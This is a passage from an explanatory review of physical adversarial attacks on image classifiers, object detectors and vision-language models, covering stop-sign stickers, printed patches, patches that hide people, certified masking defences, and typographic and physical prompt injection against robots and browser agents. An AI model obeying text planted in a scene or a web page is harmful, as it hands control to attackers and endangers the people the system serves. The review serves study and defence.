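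They attacked two small traffic-sign classifiers, LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mainly on German ones. For the stationary tests, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, though they tried 45 and 60 degrees only at 5 feet. Black and white stickers made LISA-CNN classify a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. A version for GTSRB-CNN produced "Speed Limit 80" in 12. Stickers disguised as graffiti worked on LISA-CNN in 10, and all five failures were within 10 feet, so this attack was more reliable from further away.

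For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone on a car, starting about 250 feet away and travelling at up to 20 miles per hour. The black and white stickers fooled LISA-CNN in 84.8% of the sampled frames and GTSRB-CNN in 87.5%. At those rates, a majority vote across frames, the safeguard Lu and colleagues had proposed, would usually be wrong too, at least for these classifiers.

Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, so their test does not show whether the attack works on detectors. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same pictures and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most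 of the effect of distance and slant before the classifier sees it. A detector's boxes are less exact, so a pattern would also have to work when it is off-centre.

Cropping explains only part of the difference. When Eykholt and colleagues used random crops that kept most of the sign, the rate for the chosen label fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still misclassified the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. They had also tuned the stickers to small classifiers, and nothing in the design would make the stickers transfer to a detector. Lu and colleagues said that nobody had shown a physical attack on a detector, but they did not claim that such an attack was impossible.

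### Attacks aimed at detectors

Two months later, three of the four objectors produced such an attack themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised the whole surface of a stop sign to fool Faster R-CNN, using frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs. The detector found their most heavily altered sign in 1 of 35 frames when there were trees behind it, compared with 29 of 35 for an ordinary sign. When the same altered sign was against the sky, the detector found it in 22 of 24 close-up frames. Less altered designs rarely worked once printed, and patterns confined to a small part of the sign worked only occasionally, even as digital images.

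*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) applied expectation over transformation to make altered stop signs that fool the object detector Faster R-CNN. Chen and colleagues changed only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering. In a car park, they drove from about 200 feet away towards a real sign and one altered to be detected as a person. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame. It recognised the altered sign in only 1 of 405 frames, reported a person in 190, and found nothing in the rest. The attack failed at 60 degrees, an angle they hadn't simulated. It also transferred poorly to seven other detectors, each of which recognised a sign made without a target label as a stop sign in at least 12 of 15 photographs.

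Stickers covering part of the sign can also work. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted RP2 to attack YOLO v2, which then missed the sign in 63.5% of outdoor frames filmed from within 30 feet. Faster R-CNN, which was not used to design the stickers, missed it in 18.9%. An attacker who knows the detector can therefore hide a sign for much of a car's approach, but the changes are conspicuous and there is little assurance that they will work on a different model.

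### Cars that remember signs

Many driver assistance systems track objects across frames instead of acting on single frames. Tracking typically keeps an object for up to three seconds after it was last detected, so a few missed frames do no harm. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking makes attacks harder but doesn't stop carefully designed ones. Attacks have also succeeded against complete vehicles. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes road markings that led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic.

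In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the NDSS 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well sign attacks carry over to four recent production car models from major brands. They used three published attacks, including the 2018 version of RP2, to make stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed them on two public detectors and relied on the stickers also working on the cars. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when it should have.

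Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. With only three runs per combination, an attack that works half the time would fail every run in one case out of eight, but that can't plausibly account for 28 failures.

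Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory for longer than ordinary tracking does. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there, so these cars evidently store a sign's type and position until they pass it.

With such a memory, a sticker has to hide the sign throughout the approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. Suppose the car needs t seconds to register a sign, travels at speed v, and can see the sign from distance d. It then has about m = d/(vt) chances. If the attack succeeds with probability fⱼ at the jth chance, Wang and colleagues estimate its overall success as

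f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

For a fake sign that the attacker wants the car to see, one success is enough, so the estimate becomes

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

With five chances and a probability of 50% at each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one 97%.

Research papers often report the share of video frames in which an attack succeeds. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) does this for one of the attacks that Wang and colleagues retested. With full knowledge of the detector, that attack hid a stop sign in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a car that remembers signs it has detected was 45.1%. The figures for RP2 were 56.8% and 6.6%. The RP2 stickers worked in every frame from 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would detect the sign.

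These estimates are probably too low for hiding attacks. The formula treats the chances as independent, but a sticker that works at one distance is likely to work slightly closer too. The test drives were also slow, which gave the cars more chances to detect the sign. If a car can see a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to register it, it has about 13 chances at 5 miles per hour but only about two at 30. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 24% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 79% at 30.

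Memory can't be the whole explanation either, because the attacks never fooled the one car without it but did fool one that has it. Poor transfer to an unknown model probably accounts for many of the failures. If so, an attacker who copied a car's model could do considerably better. Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on the four cars, although by their formula these should be the easier attack.

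Some newer tests still use classifiers rather than cars. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered signs printed on A4 paper. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a real speed limit sign with RP2 stickers on it, photographed from four distances, all under 5 metres. Together, four standard networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after training with the proposed defence. The paper left attacks designed with direct access to the defended network for future work.

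## How does a single printed patch make a classifier ignore the rest of the scene?

The patch gives the network so much evidence for one class that this class scores higher than the real objects in the picture. Brown and colleagues achieved this by optimising one pattern over many random photographs, positions, sizes and angles, so that it works without depending on any particular one.

### A different goal for the attacker

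The turtle, the stop signs and the spectacle frames were each designed for a particular object or wearer. Brown and colleagues, who presented their work at a NIPS 2017 workshop, wanted an attack that needs no knowledge of the scene. They accepted a visible change in return for a sticker that one person can design and post online for others to print. The paper's appendix contains such a sticker, designed to make classifiers output "toaster".

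"Adversarial Patch" gives two reasons why a visible attack could still matter. Many systems run without a person checking each input, and people who notice the sticker may take it for art. The workshop version adds the example of an airport surveillance system that looks for weapons and laptops. A patch might defeat this system even though any guard could see the patch. Defences designed for small changes to every pixel may not help against a large change to a few pixels.

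An attack that works on almost any image was not new in itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had looked for a single pattern v that changes a classifier's answer k on most images x when added to them:

|vᵢ| ≤ ξ for every pixel value i, and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ has the same role as ε, and δ is the share of images on which the attack may fail. The algorithm goes through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the network's answer, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then trims the result back to the size limit. With ξ = 10, the patterns changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of validation images.

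A patch can be an object in the scene because it completely replaces a small part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged. A universal perturbation changes every pixel slightly, so an attacker would have to alter the image file or cover the whole lens. Brown and colleagues also choose the wrong label in advance, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm pushed most images to one of a few "dominant" labels that they had not chosen.

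### The patch operator and the objective

To describe pasting mathematically, Brown and colleagues define a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t). It takes a patch p, an image x, a location l and a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. It first transforms the patch and then places it on the image at location l. The output is the patched image. If p′ is the transformed patch in its final position, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, then

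A(p, x, l, t) = m · p′ + (1 − m) · x

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. The best patch p̂ for a target class ŷ is the one that maximises

E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where E is the average over images x from a training set, locations l and transformations t. This is a form of expectation over transformation, but the average now also covers the images, and there is no penalty for visible changes.

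Because of the logarithm, raising the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 improves the objective as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Scenes where the patch fails therefore contribute much more to the gradient than scenes where it already works.

In each training step, the code that Brown and colleagues released takes a batch of photographs. For each one, it randomly chooses the circular patch's diameter (from a tenth of the image's width to the full width), rotation (up to 22.5 degrees either way) and position (within the frame). It pastes in the patch, runs the pictures through the network, and computes the cross-entropy loss as if "toaster" were the right answer for all of them. As with the turtle, the program then averages the gradients, adjusts the patch's pixels and starts again with new random choices. The code uses 500 steps for a patch aimed at one network. For five networks,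 it ran 1,000 rounds in 63 minutes.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) illustrate the effect of this averaging in *LaVAN*. They first optimised a patch for a single photograph and position, and moving it by one pixel was enough to bring back the original label. When they instead drew a new photograph and position at every step, the resulting patches worked in most positions and on photographs not used in training them.

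The patch's information about toasters comes from the network's weights, not from training photographs chosen for their toasters. A BBC News article, *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech*, reported instead that the team made its patterns by sampling hundreds of pictures of toasters. Brown and colleagues noted that the patch still sometimes resembles its target, and Karmon and colleagues found fur, eyes and overall shapes in theirs.

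Brown and colleagues wrote that the attacker doesn't need to know the lighting or camera angle in advance, but the released training code doesn't vary the light or tilt the patch away from the camera. It rotates the patch within the picture, and it doesn't simulate the effects of printing. The instructions for the printable sticker recommend keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

### How large the patch has to be

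Brown and colleagues tested their patches digitally on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They compared four patterns:

- a white-box patch trained and tested on one network
- a white-box ensemble patch trained on all five, with the success rate averaged over them
- a black-box patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth
- a picture of a real toaster, as a control

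For each patch size, they pasted the pattern at random positions into 400 random test images and counted how often the network classified the image as "toaster". With 400 images, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

The paper gives these results only as curves, which Karmon and colleagues read as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A circle of that area is a little over a third as wide as the image. The picture of a real toaster succeeded much less often, even at larger sizes.

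The released code also printed results for a few small tests, with patterns covering about 20% of the image:

| Pattern | Trained on | Tested on | Answer "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box patch | Xception | Xception | 15 of 16 images |
| Black-box patch | The four networks other than VGG19 | VGG19 | 14 of 16 images |
| Picture of a real toaster | – | Inception v3 | 1 of 16 images |

Sixteen images are too few to estimate rates precisely. The black-box result, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 97%. But the gap between the patches and the picture of a real toaster is far too large to be due to chance. It also rules out the possibility that the patch works by covering the object, because the toaster picture covered just as much.

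The black-box test was probably easy, because VGG19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG16, one of the four training networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found that a universal perturbation made on VGG16 changed VGG16's answer on 78% of images and VGG19's on 73%. On four other networks, it changed the answer on only 56% to 63%.

Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested transfer more broadly in *ImageNet-Patch*. They used Brown and colleagues' ensemble method to train ten patches, each for a different target class, on three older or smaller networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet). Each patch covered 5% of the image. These networks gave the target label for 26% to 61% of 5,000 test images. Three ordinary networks not used in training gave it for only 2% to 11%, although it was often among their five most probable answers.

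The smaller patches and the choice of training networks may have lowered these rates. Even so, an attacker who doesn't know the model seems to need a much larger patch to get a particular answer. Causing any mistake at all is easier. The accuracy of Inception v3, one of the three unfamiliar networks, fell from 70% to 41%, though some of that loss comes from covering part of the picture.

Much smaller patches can work when the attacker knows the network and controls the placement. Karmon and colleagues used squares covering 2% of the image and put them in the bottom right corner, away from the main object. Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label 74% of the time on average, across 14 target classes and 100 unseen photographs. The team didn't design these patches to be printed or to work at different sizes and angles.

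The patch's success also depended on the target class. "Baseball" was an easy target and "volcano" a hard one, possibly because a network can recognise a baseball from a small area of texture but needs the shape of the whole scene to recognise a volcano. A success rate for "toaster" therefore may not hold for other targets.

### The banana, the disguise and the phone app

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed an ensemble patch on an ordinary colour printer. They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16 classified the picture as a banana with 97% confidence. When they added the patch to the table and took another photograph, VGG16 classified it as a toaster with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view. They also published a video but gave no success rate for printed patches, so the experiment shows that a printed patch can work on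 a network used to design it, but not how often.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make the patch look innocent by penalizing differences from a tie-dye pattern during training and using a mask shaped like a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its effect but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that it needed to cover about 35% of the image to match an undisguised patch covering 10%. A circle that size is about two-thirds as wide as the picture, so the disguised sticker is easier to notice, even though its purpose is less obvious.

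The final test used Demitasse, another company's image recognition app for phones. The printed patch had some effect on the app, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues suggested that this was partly because of the colours, since they hadn't adjusted the patch for printing as Sharif and colleagues did with their glasses. The test also combined printing with an unknown model, so it can't show which of the two weakened the attack.

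### Is the patch more salient than a real object?

Brown and colleagues attribute the effect to how image classifiers are trained. An ImageNet photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a network must learn to find the most "salient" item. The patch exploits this by being much more salient than any real object. Brown and colleagues did not define or measure salience, so how to interpret later evidence depends on what one takes the word to mean.

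A patch can make the network classify a banana as a toaster even if the network still detects the banana as strongly as before. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, raising one class's score lowers the probability of every other class. Suppose the banana's score is 10 and the toaster's is 2, with all others negligible. The banana's probability is then over 99.9%. If the patch raises the toaster's score to 15 and leaves the banana's at 10, the banana's probability drops to 0.7%.

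The results of Pintor and colleagues suggest that real patches do some of both. On ResNet18, the patches cut the share of images with the right label ranked first from 70% to 29%, but the right label stayed in the top five for 54%, down from 88%. On SqueezeNet, the top-five share fell from 80% to 26%, so the right label usually fell out of the top five.

One way to measure a patch's salience is by the strength of the signals it produces inside the network. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found that universal patches usually produce feature vectors of very large norm, or length, in the deep layers of convolutional networks. A feature vector is the list of numbers by which a layer describes one region of the picture. Inception v3 ends with a grid of 64 such regions and averages their vectors before computing the class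 scores. If a patch covered six regions, about a tenth of the picture, and made their vectors ten times as long as the rest, those six would contribute about half of the total length, 60 units against 58 from the other 58 regions combined.

Universal perturbations seem to work in a similar way. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) ran a photograph, a universal perturbation and the sum of the two through VGG19 and compared the 1,000 class scores. For a perturbation aimed at "sea lion", the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. They concluded that the perturbation supplies the features and the photograph behaves like noise. Perturbations made for a single image showed the opposite pattern, with the scores for the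 sum still following those for the photograph. An attack that must work on any image can't rely on the image's contents, so the attack has to supply its own evidence for the target class. This reasoning applies to patches too, although Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

Other researchers have studied which parts of an image the network's answer depends on, with conflicting results. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions supporting a given class. The researchers placed a patch in a corner of each image, covering 8% of its area. On average, 76% of the heatmap for the target class fell on the patch, which fits the salience explanation.

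But Subramanya and colleagues could also train patches to avoid the heatmap. These patches accounted for only 7% of the heatmap, less than their share of the image area, and still produced the chosen label in 78% of cases. Since the attacker changed nothing outside the patch, they concluded that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of an answer, which also weakens the first result as evidence.

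Karmon and colleagues argued against the salience explanation. They took images with a patch in the corner and used gradients to change the whole picture until the network gave the right answer again or stopped giving the wrong one. If the patch were the most salient item, the largest changes should have been there. But the patch-sized square with the most change overlapped the patch in only 0.1% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the method. A square placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 3% of the time.

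The test may be biased against finding the patch. The gradient shows where a small change would alter the scores most, which is not necessarily where the current scores come from. Training also adjusts the patch until small changes to it bring little further gain, which tends to make the gradient inside it small. The results for two kinds of patch fit this objection. The square with the largest total change overlapped the patch in under 0.2% of cases when the pixel values could take any size, but in over 5% when they had to stay within the normal range, which prevented training from fully following the gradient.

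Together, these studies support the narrower claim that a patch produces unusually strong evidence for its target class. None of them varied the labelling, so they don't test whether the patch works because networks learn from pictures that each have a single label.

But Brown and colleagues did derive a prediction from that part of the explanation. An object detector labels each object separately, and a segmentation network labels each pixel, so neither has to choose one label for the whole picture. They expected such systems to classify a toaster patch as a toaster, with no effect on the rest of the image. Later tests gave mixed results. In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the effect on convolutional networks stayed mostly near the patch. But in *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues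 designed a patch that stopped a detector from finding the other objects in the scene.

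## Do patches also work on object detectors and vision-language models, and can they be stopped?

Patches also work on object detectors and vision-language models. A printed patch can hide objects from a detector, even objects the patch doesn't touch, and a few written words in a scene can mislead a model that processes images and text together. Defences with complete proofs guarantee the right answer on about 63% of ImageNet pictures, and only against a single patch covering about 2% of the image.

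### Hiding objects that the patch doesn't touch

The prediction by Brown and colleagues that a patch would leave a detector's other results unchanged did not hold in general. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, described a patch that makes a detector miss the other objects. They did not try to raise the score of a chosen class. Instead, they looked for the patch δ that most increases the detector's loss on the objects really present:

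maximise E[ J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y) ]

Here h is the detector, y lists the correct boxes and labels for image x, and A is again the operator that pastes in the transformed patch. They searched for δ with the basic iterative method, using randomly chosen photographs and transformations and keeping the patch's colours within the range an image can store.

Lee and Kolter attacked YOLOv3, a later version of the YOLO detector, on images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in pictures 416 pixels wide, so it covered 4% to 8% of the image. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well it finds objects of each class without false alarms, averaged over the classes. The score depends on how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. The table also includes DPatch, an earlier attack that they adapted so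 that its colours stayed within the valid range.

| Minimum confidence | mAP, no patch | mAP, DPatch | mAP, Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

At the same confidence setting, Lee and Kolter's patch cut the score by 75% to 82%. Their conclusion describes a drop from 55.4% to single digits, but that compares scores at different settings. Some of the loss occurs simply because a randomly placed patch sometimes covers an object. Lee and Kolter found DPatch only marginally stronger than a random image, so covering probably explains no more than about 16 of the 42 points lost at the lowest setting.

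YOLO divides the picture into a grid, and each cell separately predicts boxes for the objects centred there. Each prediction depends on a large part of the picture, known as the cell's receptive field, so a patch can change the scores of cells some distance away. In the examples that Lee and Kolter plotted, most of the detector's candidate boxes clustered around the patch.

DPatch's loss treats the patch as the only object in the picture and assigns it to a single grid cell, so once the detector recognises the patch, the attack gains little from suppressing anything else. In practice, DPatch often failed because the detector found the patch with high confidence but kept finding the other objects, much as Brown and colleagues had predicted. Their prediction seems roughly right for a patch that imitates an object, but wrong for one optimised to suppress the rest of the scene.

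Lee and Kolter also printed their patch on ordinary paper and showed it to a webcam running YOLOv3. It kept the detector from finding even moving objects, as long as the patch stayed still. It had less effect on distant objects, and when placed at the side of the picture it failed to suppress the most confident detections. They gave no success rate for the printed version. They suggested that a sign on the pavement could stop a self-driving car from detecting pedestrians and other cars, but in their digital tests people and cars were among the classes the patch suppressed least.

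### Hiding a person behind a board

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) had the simpler aim of hiding the person holding the patch. People are harder to hide than stop signs because their clothes, poses and builds vary. The researchers ran YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the patch at the centre of each person it detected, and adjusted the patch to lower the detector's scores. They randomly varied the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast, and penalised unprintable colours and abrupt colour changes, as Sharif and colleagues had for their glasses.

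YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all, and a separate score for each class. The choice of which score to attack made a large difference:

| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers the product of both scores | 39.3% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5% |

These percentages count only people whom YOLOv2 had found without a patch. An attack on the "person" score tends to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch that lowered the product of the "person" and objectness scores ended up looking like a teddy bear to both the detector and people. Lowering the objectness score removes the box altogether.

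Thys and colleagues tested the patch physically by printing it on a board about 40 cm square. In their video, it usually hid the person holding it, but it had to be held in the right position. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, so an intruder would need to know roughly which detector the camera uses.

### Finding the patch, or limiting its influence

Many defences try to find the patch by looking for a sign such as unusually sharp detail or a small region with an outsized effect on the model's answer, and then blank out or smooth that region. But an attacker who knows the sign can optimise a patch that doesn't show it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares 11 defences and includes such adaptive attacks, but leaves patches printed on clothes or cars to future work.

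Other defences limit how far one region can affect the output. In the simplest version, a network classifies many small windows of the picture separately, and each result counts as one vote. Suppose a patch can touch at most 9 of 100 windows. Each affected window can move one vote from the right class to a wrong one, which reduces the lead by two. If the right class leads by more than 18 votes, no patch of that size can overturn the result, whatever it looks like.

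*PatchGuard* (2020) combines small receptive fields with a step that detects and masks suspicious features before the network combines them to classify the picture. This lowers accuracy, because a network limited to small windows can't use the overall shape of an object. On ImageNet, its best version classified 54.6% of unattacked pictures correctly, whereas ordinary networks reach 80% to 90%.

### Why a certificate is possible

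A certificate is a proof that no patch up to a given size can change a classifier's answer for a particular picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to obtain one with any classifier by covering parts of the picture with blank masks.

Suppose an image is a strip of six pixels, and an attacker can replace any two neighbouring ones. The defender prepares five masks, one for each place the patch could be: pixels 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–6. Before any attack, the defender tests the classifier on the clean strip with every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. In this example, the classifier outputs "stop sign" in all 15 tests. The attacker then replaces pixels 3–4, trying to change the output to "yield".

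1. The defence applies each mask on its own. The mask on pixels 3–4 hides the whole patch, so the classifier sees exactly what it saw in one of the clean tests and answers "stop sign". The attacker can influence only the other four answers.
2. If all four become "yield", the defence examines the one that disagrees. It keeps the mask on pixels 3–4 and adds each of the five masks in turn. The patch stays hidden, the classifier answers "stop sign" five times, and the defence accepts that answer.
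3. If the attacker changes only one answer to "yield", that answer is now the one that disagrees. The defence again adds each mask in turn. When it adds the mask on pixels 3–4, the patch disappears and the answer returns to "stop sign". The second-round answers conflict, so the defence rejects "yield" and goes with the majority, "stop sign".

The argument doesn't depend on the patch's appearance or on what the attacker knows. But the defender must assume a maximum patch size, and the guarantee doesn't hold for larger patches.

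A photograph has too many possible patch positions to give each its own mask, so Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels cover every position, and a full check takes 666 tests. Larger masks also hide more of the object. On the six-pixel strip, three masks over pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 would cover every patch position, but the first and last together would hide the whole strip, leaving nothing to classify.

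### How good the certificates are

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) kept Xiang and colleagues' procedure but trained the classifier on the mask positions that confused it most. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defence that can also certify pictures already containing a patch, and compared it with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

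The table shows ImageNet results for a square patch covering about 2% of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the defence provably classifies correctly under any attack with such a patch.

| Defence | Results from | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Xiang and colleagues | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
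| PatchCleanser, improved training | Saha and colleagues | 82.0% | 63.1% |
| CertMask | Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 39.5% |

The highest figure, 75.5%, is doubtful as a guarantee. Lyu and colleagues prove that at least k of their masks will hide any patch, but their theorems don't cover the voting rule. When the answers differ, the rule picks a class that appears exactly k times, or the majority class if there is none. Suppose two of ten masks hide the patch. An attacker who controls the other eight answers could leave one correct and change seven to the same wrong class. The right class then appears three times instead of two, so the rule picks the wrong majority class. Unless the certification includes a check that rules this out, 63.1% is the safer figure for the state of the art.

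MRCert scores lower because it offers a different kind of guarantee. An ordinary certificate starts from a clean picture with a known label, so it shows how a defence performs on a test set, but the user of a deployed camera can't use it to decide whether to trust the current answer. Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at once to certify answers after deployment, assuming that each input is either clean or contains a patch within the size limit. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the pictures where the attack fooled the undefended network, MRCert gave a correct and certified answer for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none.

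Certified accuracy also falls quickly as the patch grows. Xiang and colleagues reported 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, which covers about 8% of the image. The toaster patch was slightly larger, needing about 10% of the image to work reliably. Splitting the same area into two patches also helps the attacker. On 500 images, the defence certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

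Traffic signs are a hard case because their meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to normally trained classifiers of German signs and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A mask over the digits makes speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike, and they could not certify any speed-limit signs with the smaller of their two networks. Training the networks on masked signs raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The study used only digital patches, and its comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because Xiang and colleagues had also trained their classifiers on pictures with random parts blanked out.

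A defence that raises an alarm is easier to certify than one that recovers the right label, and it may be enough if the system can hand over to a person. In Xiang and colleagues' comparison, an alarm-based defence called Minority Reports reached 74.3% for a 2% patch on ImageNet. But an attacker can disable such a system by setting off the alarm continually, so this defence is of little use in a car without a driver.

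### Misleading words in a scene

Some models can be misled without any optimisation. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers in a shared space. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of an apple" and choosing the closest. CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, many of which contain writing, and a word written in a picture can move the picture closer to the caption for that word. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) demonstrated what they called a typographic attack. They stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

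The weakness extends beyond CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites SCAM, a benchmark on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models fell by an average of 26%. On that benchmark, digitally added text had much the same effect as real handwriting, so digital tests are probably a fair guide to physical ones.

Newer models can answer questions and follow instructions as well as match captions, so written text can cause harm in two ways. It can misname an object, as on the apple, or give the model a command. An attack called SceneTAP uses a language model to choose wording and placement that look natural in the scene. According to *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), SceneTAP's text still works after it is printed and rephotographed.

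Attacks on robots and vehicles are more serious because a wrong answer can cause a wrong movement. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, in which text in the scene changes what a robot does. Tests of CHAI included driving agents and a real robotic vehicle. The paper's own attack uses text chosen to make a robot's model reason for too long, so the answer may be correct but late.

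*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) identifies browser and computer-use agents as especially exposed to the same problem, because a web page or app window can contain an attacker's text. The study measures how often models follow such text as its size changes or as blur, rotation and noise make it harder to read. It also examines whether the similarity between the text and the image in a model's internal representation predicts the attack's success. If it does, a defender could estimate the risk without running a full attack on every model.

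Like an optimised patch, misleading text is visible, takes up a small part of the scene and leaves the object itself intact, yet can outweigh the evidence the object provides. The differences between them matter more for defence. An optimised patch exploits patterns peculiar to the networks used to make it, so it often transfers poorly to others. Misleading text exploits the ability to read, which designers want because it makes a robot more useful. An attacker can therefore write a misleading label without access to any model, and the label may work on many of them. However, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* describes most earlier attacks as tied to a particular task, question or model, and as fragile under varied physical conditions.

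The masking proof doesn't depend on what a patch shows, so in principle it also covers a written label on an object that CLIP classifies, provided the label fits inside the assumed square. It doesn't extend easily to models that write free-form answers, because a model can word the same answer differently for two masked copies of a scene. Blanking out all text isn't a solution either, since a driving system has to read real signs.

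### Patches as a way to study networks

An optimised patch also gives clues about which features a network relies on. Lee and Kolter's patch developed zebra stripes, which they took to be especially salient to the detector. At the lowest confidence setting, zebras also had the lowest detection score of any class, 1.3%, as one would expect if the stripes were causing false zebra detections.

Many patches are too abstract to interpret in this way. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2021) therefore used an image generator to produce patches with recognisable features. They used these patches to guess which features a classifier wrongly associates with a class, and tested each guess by pasting an ordinary photograph of the feature into another picture. If the classifier switches to the predicted wrong class, the association is real and not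 a quirk of the optimised pattern. This is stronger evidence than a Grad-CAM heatmap because the researcher changes the picture and sees how the classification responds.

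## How can an input make a classifier perform a different task?

A fixed pattern placed around a small picture can make a classifier perform a different task on that picture. The attacker uses gradients to find this pattern, called an adversarial program, without changing the network's weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed and colleagues used such programs to make six ImageNet networks count squares, classify handwritten digits and sort small photographs into new classes. The networks classified about 95% to 97.5% of the digits correctly, although they had been trained only on ImageNet photographs.

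### Getting a function out of the network

The toaster patch works when the network's output no longer depends on the rest of the scene, but an adversarial program works only if the output varies with the small picture in the middle in the way the attacker's task requires.

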